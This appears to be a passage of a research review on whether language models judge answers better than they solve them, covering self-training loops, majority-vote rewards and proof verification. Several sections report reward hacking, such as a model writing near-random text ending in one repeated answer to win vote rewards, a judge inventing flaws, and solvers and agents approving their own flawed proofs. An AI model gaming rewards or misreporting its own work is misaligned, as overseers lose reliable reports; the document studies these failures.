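Claude's 73% agreement with Reddit readers can't show that it judges stories better than it writes them. Stories aren't right or wrong, so Claude's writing has no accuracy score to compare with the 73%. The stories it judged were also written by people.

Davidson and colleagues, who call such gaps aesthetic, cite evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. That would be a gap in the everyday sense. Researchers could measure it by applying Saunders and colleagues' method to stories. A model would choose between two of its own drafts, and readers who didn't know its choice would say which they preferred. If readers agreed with the model more than half the time, its choices would be improving its writing. A preference for its own style wouldn't explain the agreement, since both drafts would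 share that style.

Fein and colleagues came close to running this test. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of the trained judges picked the best and the worst. Readers preferred the judge's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41% of the time. The advantage over an average draft was probably smaller than the advantage over the worst. The judge was also a separate model trained on people's votes, so the result shows that a model can learn some of what readers like, but not that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could already judge this themselves.

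Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no such training, agreed with readers about these stories no more often than chance, so using it to choose between drafts would not have given readers stories they liked better.

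## Which tasks let a model improve by judging its own answers

If a model judges better than it solves, it can in principle train itself by learning to produce the answers it accepts. This should work only on tasks with a gap between judging and solving, so self-training offers another test of the three views.

Song and colleagues describe the process as a loop:

1. The model answers each question many times.
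2. It judges every answer.
3. A program keeps the answers with the best verdicts.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like these.
5. The new model begins the next round.

The rise in accuracy from one round to the next is at least

$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \ge \text{gap}(f_t) - \varepsilon.$$

*J(f<sub>t</sub>)* is the model's accuracy in round *t*, the gap is the generation–verification gap, and *ε* allows for training that doesn't fully reproduce the quality of the filtered answers. The loop works only if the answers vary, because a filter can't improve on 100 copies of the same answer, and if the verdicts favour right answers over wrong ones.

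### Mathematics, facts and small Sudoku grids

In 2024, Song and colleagues measured the gap for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They avoided models with further training because that training sometimes already includes a form of self-improvement. Each model answered every question 128 times and judged each answer once. The table gives the Qwen-2 models' gaps in percentage points.

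| Parameters | GSM8K: accuracy | Gap | Natural Questions: accuracy | Gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.2 | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 1.3 | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.4 | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.5 | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, all the medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they wrote a chain of thought before their verdict. One-word verdicts were less reliable. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model used them to select the top-rated 20% of its answers, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points.

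Larger models removed a larger share of their remaining errors, though they didn't gain more points. In the Qwen-1.5 family, this share, called the relative gap, rose from 3% at 1.8 billion parameters to 15% at 72 billion, with a dip at 7 billion, when models scored answers from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in the model's original training.

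On Natural Questions, the gap stayed below one point for every model, regardless of size, as the researchers had expected for factual recall. But the models gave only one-word verdicts on these questions, so the test was less thorough than the mathematics test. Filtering also can't recover facts that a model would judge correct but never produces.

The Sudoku test used 288 four-by-four puzzles. Filtering nearly tripled the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B, from 8.8% to 25.8%. No model below about 70 billion parameters gained even one point. Of the larger models, Llama 3.1 70B gained 5.5 points and Qwen-1.5 72B gained 1.2, but Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B lost accuracy.

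When a solver is almost always wrong, a judge has few right answers to select, but this doesn't fully explain the small models' results. A judge that accepted 90% of right grids and 30% of wrong ones would have raised Qwen-2 7B's accuracy from 2.1% to about 6%. The model's accuracy didn't rise at all, so it evidently couldn't tell its right grids from its wrong ones.

### Why Sudoku was harder to judge than arithmetic

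The search view predicts a larger gap on Sudoku than on school mathematics, but only a few of the largest models showed one. Song and colleagues conjecture that most models' training text included examples of people checking mathematics but not Sudoku grids. A small model could then check mathematics by imitating those examples, but would need more general reasoning to check Sudoku.

This is the familiarity view, but the researchers formed the conjecture after seeing the results, and they didn't measure how often either kind of check appeared in the training text. Another possible explanation is the work involved in checking. The models received each puzzle as a string of 16 digits, so to check the first column they had to pick out the first, fifth, ninth and thirteenth digits. Small mistakes in doing this add up over the 12 rows, columns and boxes, and larger models may make fewer of them.

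### Gains that stop after two or three rounds

Song and colleagues ran the whole loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for the 72-billion-parameter model as for the 7-billion-parameter one. With one-word verdicts, it disappeared after one round. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it took about four rounds.

Some of the improvement in the first round came from learning to write the final answer in the format the test required, not from judging. This is why the two smaller models gained more than their gap allowed.

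The gap should shrink as the solver catches up with the judge. If each round converts the whole gap into accuracy and leaves a new gap half as large, a first gain of four points can grow to at most eight in total. After several rounds, the models' answers had also become less varied, and the models were more likely to be right in one or a few attempts but less likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts.

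A control experiment helps explain this loss. It didn't occur when the researchers filtered a 7-billion-parameter model's answers with the answer key, but it did when the 72-billion-parameter model did the judging. An imperfect judge accepts some common wrong answers, and training on them makes the model less likely to give right answers that it gave only occasionally.

A model can also revise its answers without further training. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes became less accurate. Revision is riskier than filtering many answers, because a model that wrongly rejects its only right answer may replace it with a wrong one.

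### Sharpening what the model already prefers

Theorists call the underlying process sharpening, because training concentrates a model's probability on answers it already favours. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues studied models that score each answer by the probability they assign it. They proved that training on the best-scoring answers is optimal under certain conditions on how well the model's own answers cover the good ones.

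He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed a related method that rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. If the model gives this answer with probability *p*, a complete update changes the probability to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

The number *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Suppose *β* is 1, and a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and other answers the rest of the time. Three complete updates raise the wrong answer's share to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, while the right answer's share falls to 21%, 10% and 4%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the favoured answer is right.

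In practice, each training step moves only part of the way. The researchers also trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding confident answers. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. It changed a wrong answer to a right one in two cases and a right answer to a wrong one in one case.

### Replacing the judge with a vote

Many recent methods reward the model's most common answer instead of asking the model to judge its answers. This resembles a judge that solves each problem again and accepts the answers that match its own. Voting only counts matching answers, so it doesn't benefit when an answer is easier to check than to produce.

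Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested self-training on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* The model answered each problem 32 times, and reinforcement learning rewarded the answers that matched the majority. On two of three training sets, this method at its peak worked about as well as training with the answer key, and it roughly doubled the model's original accuracy on new competition problems.

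On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with the answer key kept improving the model. Rewards rose sharply as accuracy fell, because the model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. Such answers always agree with each other, so they earn the highest possible reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping early, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of problems with known answers.

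He et al. found the same rise and fall in a smaller Qwen model under nearly every training setting they tried. Even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. Rewards for confidence failed in other ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding certainty about each word led to repetition.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports experiments in which the accuracy of ordinary majority votes peaked early and then fell sharply, particularly on harder questions. The paper's method, which compares answers to a question with answers to a reworded version, kept its votes accurate for longer.

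Whether voting works also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found lasting gains only in a Qwen model that had trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. A general Qwen model improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

Rahman and colleagues then trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions that included the reasoning. Afterwards the model improved under majority voting, which the standard version had not done. Solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect. This is stronger evidence for the importance of familiarity than the Sudoku conjecture, because the researchers controlled the training. But familiarity with mathematics also improves solving, which improves the answers being voted on, so the experiment doesn't show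 that the model became a better judge.

### Why some wrong rewards do little harm

Sharpening can't explain how a model improves on problems where its most common answer is wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by majority vote and tested it on hard problems it had not trained on. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

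Their explanation is that each training step adds up the changes computed from a large batch of problems and applies the sum to one set of parameters. Wrong rewards on different problems therefore largely cancel out if they push the model in unrelated directions, but accumulate if they all push it the same way.

The researchers tested this by altering correct rewards and comparing the direction in which the model changed with the direction it changes under correct rewards. A score of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they point away from each other.

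| Source of the errors | Share of answers with a wrong reward | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
| Rejecting the longest right answers and accepting the shortest wrong ones | 20% | 0.29 |
| The same rule, more errors | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

(The 1.01 is within the margin of error of 1.) A judge's false positive and false negative rates therefore don't determine whether it is safe to train on its verdicts. A judge that consistently favors short answers could do more damage than a less accurate judge whose mistakes are random.

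The result covers only the start of training, and training with the answer key still worked better. After 20 steps, the model's majority answers on MATH-500 were right 84.5% of the time with the answer key and 77.2% with training by vote, up from 74.7% before training. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors of successive steps were slightly more alike than chance would explain, so the errors may build up over a longer run.

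They expect more trouble when a model trains repeatedly on the same problems, but He and colleagues found the reverse. Over 600 steps, training collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. Training on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong still improved results on other problems. He and colleagues think the model memorises answers to a small set without changing its general behaviour much. Neither study tested the other's explanation directly.

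### Learning from several models

Feng and colleagues tried to avoid the limits of a single model by training three small ones together. The models answer a question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. The method then scores every earlier answer by how much it helps its own author to predict the reference:

$$r = \log p(\text{reference} \mid \text{question, answer}) - \log p(\text{reference} \mid \text{question}).$$

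A high score means that the answer already points towards the reference, so the method trains the model that wrote it less on that answer. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems, and the average gap between judging and solving shrank by 26% to 40%. The gains levelled off as training continued, much as they did for single models.

The scoring rule probably doesn't explain these gains. It gives low scores, and so more weight, to answers that point away from the reference, but the model then trains on those answers, which should make it more likely to repeat them. The gains may instead come from training on answers that the models wrote after reading each other's work.

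### Training on verdicts from a program

A conventional program can judge answers the same way even as the model changes. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared several rules for choosing which solutions to train on. In each of five rounds, a small Qwen reasoning model wrote eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem.

The strictest rule required the final answer to match an answer key. A program also recalculated the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed without explanation, and rejected impossible results such as a negative number of people. It discarded about a third of the solutions with correct final answers.

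| Solutions used for training | GSM8K after five rounds | MATH-500 after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5% | 45.5% |
| One random solution per problem | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Those with the majority answer | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Those with the right answer | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Those that also passed the step checks | 91.0% | 51.2% |

Unfiltered training made the model worse, even on problems unlike those it had trained on. With the step checks, accuracy rose in every round on both tests, while with the other two filters it peaked by the third round.

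Zhang concludes that the checks remove lucky guesses, in which faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer. This is plausible, but the program let a solution pass if 80% of the calculations it could read were right, so some faulty steps remained. The test also cut off solutions at 2,048 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to finish sooner. The program and the answer key judged the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have improved this much by judging itself.

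In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) used a sound checker to help train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan. They first trained the model on example plans from ten puzzle families, because before this it produced too few valid plans for the checker to reward. After this stage, 51.9% of its plans were valid. The checker then rewarded valid plans, gave a little credit to plans that missed the goal but used only possible actions, and penalised impossible actions. Within half a pass through the data, the share of valid plans rose to 80.1%.

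On two families that it had never seen, the model solved none of 500 problems, with or without this training. Its actions were mostly possible, but its plans wandered or repeated themselves without reaching the goal. Perfect verdicts can therefore help a model to solve more problems of a familiar kind without teaching it a general method. (This was one small model, and ten families may be too few to learn from.)

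### Checks that an unrelated answer fails

The best evidence that a model can judge its own answers usefully throughout a long training run comes from Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. In an experiment by He and colleagues, two Qwen base models judged their own expressions and were rewarded for the ones they accepted. Around step 200, their verdicts became less accurate as the models found incorrect expressions that they accepted. The accuracy of the verdicts then recovered, and the share of expressions that were actually correct kept rising.

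An instruction-following version of the smaller model did better still, rising from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. It improved with either of two judging prompts, while the base version improved with only one. The base models also did better when rewarded according to their own verdicts than when rewarded for confidence, but the researchers didn't compare self-judging with majority voting on this puzzle.

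Countdown differs from the tasks that ended in collapse because the question contains everything needed to check an answer. To judge an expression, the model only has to check whether it uses the given numbers and calculate its value. An answer that ignores the question fails this check, but a majority vote would reward it if the model repeated it often enough. Sudoku has the same property, but most of the models that Song and colleagues tested couldn't reliably check solutions. For a question about a single fact, the model can compare the answer only with its own memory, so training on its judgments mostly reinforces what is already in that memory.

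## How training on reasoning changed the gap

Training on reasoning changed the gap between judging and solving, so the gap doesn't depend only on the task. On tasks with a short final answer, reasoning models gain almost nothing from judging their own answers, although they have become better at judging other models' answers. They still notice faulty questions more often when judging than when solving, and they can still get better mathematical proofs by choosing among several of their own. Researchers have also widened the gap for proofs by training a model to judge them.

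### Checking while solving

A reasoning model writes at length before it answers, and uses some of that writing to check its work. It may solve an equation, substitute the result back in, and start again if it doesn't fit. A separate judge then receives only the answers that passed these checks.

In the earlier example, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises a solver's accuracy from 60% to 82%. If a reasoning model runs the same check inside its chain of thought and keeps trying until an answer passes, its accuracy as a solver is already 82%. A second check with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, would raise this to 93%, a gain of 11 points instead of 22. If the second check repeats the first one's verdicts, it accepts every answer and accuracy stays at 82%.

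Lu and colleagues suggest this is why Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained so little from self-verification, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more. They searched the solvers' outputs on all nine benchmarks for expressions such as "let me check", "reconsider" and "that's wrong". At least one of these appeared in 96% of Qwen3 outputs and 73% of DeepSeek outputs, but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from the two older families.

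Counting expressions is a rough way to measure checking, because a model can write a listed expression such as "wait" without checking anything, or check a result without using any of them. Four model families are also too few to separate the effect of checking from other changes between older and newer models. A better test would be to stop a reasoning model from checking while it solves and see whether a separate check becomes useful again.

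### Qwen models before and after training

Lu and colleagues also compared the base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with the versions that had gone through further training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning. Average solving accuracy rose by 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 points for Qwen3. (Some of this may come from learning to follow instructions, since the researchers blame unfamiliarity with the question format for the low scores of Llama 3's base models.)

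After training, the models rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own incorrect ones. Verifier gain from self-verification fell in both families, while the gain from judging other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

Self-verification would probably have helped less even if the models' judging had stayed the same, because a more accurate solver leaves fewer mistakes to catch. But having fewer mistakes can't explain the higher false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the models accepted. Either the models had become more lenient, or their remaining mistakes were harder for them to spot.

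The results for other families favour the second explanation. Those judges evaluated answers from nearly the same solvers before and after training, and a judge that had only become more lenient would probably have done worse. So training seems to have improved the models' judging, while their own answers contained fewer errors that they could correct.

The largest models in the study had 72 billion parameters, and the largest Qwen3 model with a base version for comparison had 14 billion. The DeepSeek models were small Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The pattern may differ in much larger models.

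### Checking the question instead of the answer

A model that checks its answer normally assumes the question is sound. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tested what happens when the question contradicts itself. In one US tax case, Alice earned $39,212, her husband Bob earned nothing, and they filed separately. Alice's tax was $6,621. The researchers added a sentence saying that the couple filed jointly, and GPT-5 mini still answered $6,621. When the researchers asked it to check the facts instead, it pointed out the contradiction.

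They made 108 such cases by contradicting a person's marital status, filing status or number of dependents. Each of six models acted as a solver, which had to return an amount or decline to answer, and in a separate call as a judge, which had to say whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, incomplete, or contradictory. The first column of the table shows accuracy on the original cases, where an answer within 10% of the correct tax counts as right. The other columns cover the contradictory cases.

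| Model | Right on original cases | Declined to answer | Gave the original answer | Flagged the contradiction as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 7.4% | 22.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 43.2% | 7.4% | 77.2% |

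The first four models reasoned at length and were accurate on the original cases. As solvers, they gave the original answer to 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, but as judges they flagged 75% to 83% of the same cases. The last two models answered without lengthy reasoning. One of them, GPT-5.2, also missed most contradictions as a solver and caught most as a judge, so long reasoning can't be the only cause of the difference.

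Looking for a contradiction differs from checking the answer, because the model has to compare the facts with each other and can do so without calculating any tax. Solving the problem again is a poor way to find one. Across three attempts at each contradictory case, the four accurate models gave differing answers in only 11% to 35% of cases, because a model that ignores one of the conflicting facts tends to ignore it every time.

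The difference was largest when the facts clearly contradicted each other. The four accurate models flagged 95% to 97% of contradictions about filing status, but 30% to 59% of those about dependents. Some of the contradictions about dependents may not be real, because a taxpayer can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependent.

The instructions may explain part of the result. The judging prompt offered "contradiction" as a possible verdict, while the solving prompt only allowed the model to decline if the facts didn't determine the answer. The solver's output was a single number, so a model could have noticed the conflict and chosen one of the two facts without mentioning it. The judges were also unreliable, calling 80% of the original cases incomplete, often because the text didn't mention details such as age or deductions. They were more reliable about contradictions, wrongly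 flagging at most 5.5% of the original cases.

A developer can use that verdict to withhold an answer whenever the judge reports a contradiction. With this rule, the four accurate models declined 77% to 83% of the contradictory cases, and their accuracy on the original cases fell by at most 5.1 points.

Sadowski and Chudziak cite an earlier comparison of 20 models in which training on reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining unanswerable questions. A likely reason is that such training mostly uses problems that have an answer, so models get little practice at noticing when a problem has none.

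### Right answers with faulty proofs

A proof can reach a true conclusion through an invalid step, so checking the final answer doesn't show whether the proof is valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 people with experience of olympiad-level mathematics grade more than 5,000 proofs by language models. On competition problems with a final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% when the proof also had to be valid. The score of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell by almost 30%, although the two models found the right answer about equally often.

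Another of OpenAI's reasoning models, o4-mini, produced much more accurate proofs when it judged its own attempts. It wrote eight proofs for each of 60 difficult problems, and 26% of them were right. When it graded each proof separately and the researchers kept one with the best grade, accuracy rose to about 36%. When it compared the proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, accuracy rose to 47%. On a larger set of 134 problems, the tournament method raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Human graders decided which proofs were right, without the o4-mini summaries that had helped them elsewhere in the study.

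By contrast, Lu and colleagues found negligible gains when reasoning models judged their own short answers. The methods also differ, because a tournament makes many comparisons and never requires a judgment of whether a single proof is good enough. But the tournament result shows that a reasoning model can still have a substantial gap between judging and solving when the answer is a whole argument.

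Reasoning models were also better judges of proofs than most models without such training. In a test with 292 proofs, 36% of them correct, GPT-4.1 gave the right verdict 61% of the time, which is worse than rejecting every proof (64%). o4-mini was right 84% of the time and GPT-5 89%.

The paper calls GPT-5's judging human-level because two human graders agreed on 90.4% of proofs. This comparison is fair if the task is to match one grader's label. But that agreement rate implies that each grader was wrong about 5% of the time, so a perfect judge would match only about 95% of the labels.

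### Training a judge of proofs

Reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't reward a model for finding flaws in a proof. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious errors. They attribute the slow progress on proofs to a missing gap between judging and solving, and trained a model at DeepSeek to create one. (The results for o4-mini show that the gap wasn't missing in every model.)

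Experts first scored proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the judge earned a higher reward the closer its own score was to theirs. A judge could therefore earn a high reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the flaw. The researchers trained a second judge to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. When they added its verdicts to the reward, the average rating of the first judge's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate.

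The judge then supplied the rewards for training a solver. At first, when the solver had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even if the separate judge easily found flaws. In the final version, 76% of the reward depended on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of the solver's own assessment. The solver therefore received a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for calling the flawed proof correct, and a still higher reward for fixing the flaw.

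A better solver makes subtler mistakes, which can close the gap again. To keep the judge improving, Shao and colleagues had it examine each new proof many times and used the second judge to confirm any flaws it reported. A proof counted as right if the second judge confirmed no flaws. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels entirely replaced the experts' labels.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the final proofs. To get these results, the model kept a pool of proofs for each problem, checked every proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually found real flaws in its own proofs.

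In a smaller test with 32 attempts per problem, the proofs that the model rated highest were clearly better than its average proof. The judge that had trained the model also graded these proofs, so this is weaker evidence than the competition results. Together, the results still suggest that a model's ability to judge proofs depends heavily on whether its training rewards judging. This fits the familiarity view better than the search view, because the work needed to find or check a proof did not change.

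### How well newer models judge proofs

Models from 2026 write many valid proofs at university level but still accept many invalid ones. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on writing proofs and on judging them. The solving scores below are for 200 undergraduate problems. The judging scores are for 888 proofs, written by various models, that the researchers selected because they were hard to judge.

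| Model | Proofs right as solver | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

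If these error rates also held for a model's own undergraduate proofs, filtering would raise the share of correct proofs from 64.5% to 84% for GPT-5.5 and from 59% to 69% for Claude. The gains could be larger, because ordinary proofs are easier to judge than those used to measure the error rates, or smaller, because a model may miss more of its own mistakes. The solving scores are also uncertain, since they come from an automatic judge that rejected 21% of valid proofs in a separate test.

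On 31 harder problems that appeared in both parts of the study, models that were better at solving were usually better at rejecting invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78). They also tended to reject more valid proofs (the correlation between solving ability and accepting valid proofs was −0.49), so solving ability was only weakly related to the overall judging score. When GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, it was nearly always because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission as an error.

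Kong and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning and structural errors in its own proofs, yet these kinds made up 88% of the errors it missed as a judge. They conclude that avoiding an error and detecting it are different abilities. The comparison is weak because the proofs GPT-5.5 judged came from other models, which may have made more errors of these kinds.

In Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues' *QEDBench* (2026), experts passed 67.7% of more than 1,300 university-level proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1%, including 38% of those the experts had failed. So about 83% of the proofs it passed were right, a verifier gain of roughly 16 points. It used a grading guide for each problem, which experts had refined. Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient judge, passed 75% of the proofs the experts had failed.

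Most judges graded too leniently in combinatorics, where proofs often have to construct a new object, and some graded too harshly in complex analysis, where experts accept standard steps without a full derivation.

### Repairing a proof while reading it

A model's ability to reason can interfere with its judging. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, examined flawed proofs that models had accepted. Sometimes the model repeated the invalid step and approved it. In other cases it supplied a missing argument, which takes some skill at solving, and then approved the proof as if the argument had been there.

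One of the researchers' remedies used this habit by telling the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Across this and 11 other prompts, gpt-oss-120b identified 137 of 140 errors at least once, compared with 108 using the strictest single prompt. The judge evidently had most of the necessary knowledge, though 12 attempts also gave it more chances to find an error by luck.

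Strict prompts led models to reject many correct proofs, so Naik and colleagues developed another set of 12 checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. On one set of olympiad proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of leading models. Simply telling GPT-5.2 to check each step strictly lowered its balanced accuracy by as much as 27 points.

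Giving partial credit is harder than accepting or rejecting a proof. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models grade 48 solutions to 2025 US olympiad problems on a scale from 0 to 7, after people had planted errors in correct solutions. Two experts' agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. No model reached 0.70 under ordinary prompting, even with a correct solution and the official marking scheme. Without the correct solution and marking scheme, the best model reached 0.53.

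By contrast, Dekoninck and colleagues found that showing judges a correct solution made little difference to their yes-or-no verdicts. The marking scheme may explain the difference, since a judge can find an error without the scheme but needs it to determine how many points to deduct.

### Judging one's own proofs

Studies disagree about whether models favour their own proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues compared four models and found that three judged their own proofs less accurately than the other models' proofs. For example, o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of the others. But Gonzalez and colleagues found that judging a model from the same family had almost no effect after they adjusted for proof quality and the judge's strictness. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a DeepSeek judge was slightly less strict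 with another DeepSeek model than with other companies' models, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The preference for similar models that Lu and colleagues found on short answers is therefore less certain for proofs. One possible reason is that a proof shows its reasoning, so the judge can look for a bad step instead of solving the problem again and repeating the same mistake.

Language models still have trouble checking their own work in research-level mathematics. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs for open problems, reports that coding agents tended to approve their own flawed arguments when they wrote and checked a proof in one session. Checking in a separate call to the same model still missed many subtle flaws, so the developers made the checking stage more independent. The paper presents this as an observation from building the system and gives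 no error rates.

A more detailed check caught such flaws in a small test. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared ordinary model judges with an agent that examined each step and tried to confirm any flaw it found. The ordinary judges missed the flaws in the invalid proofs and reported nonexistent gaps in valid ones. The agent found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and approved eight of the eleven valid ones. It didn't approve the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. One of these proofs divided by numbers that the stated definition allows to be zero, although specialists normally assume they are positive.
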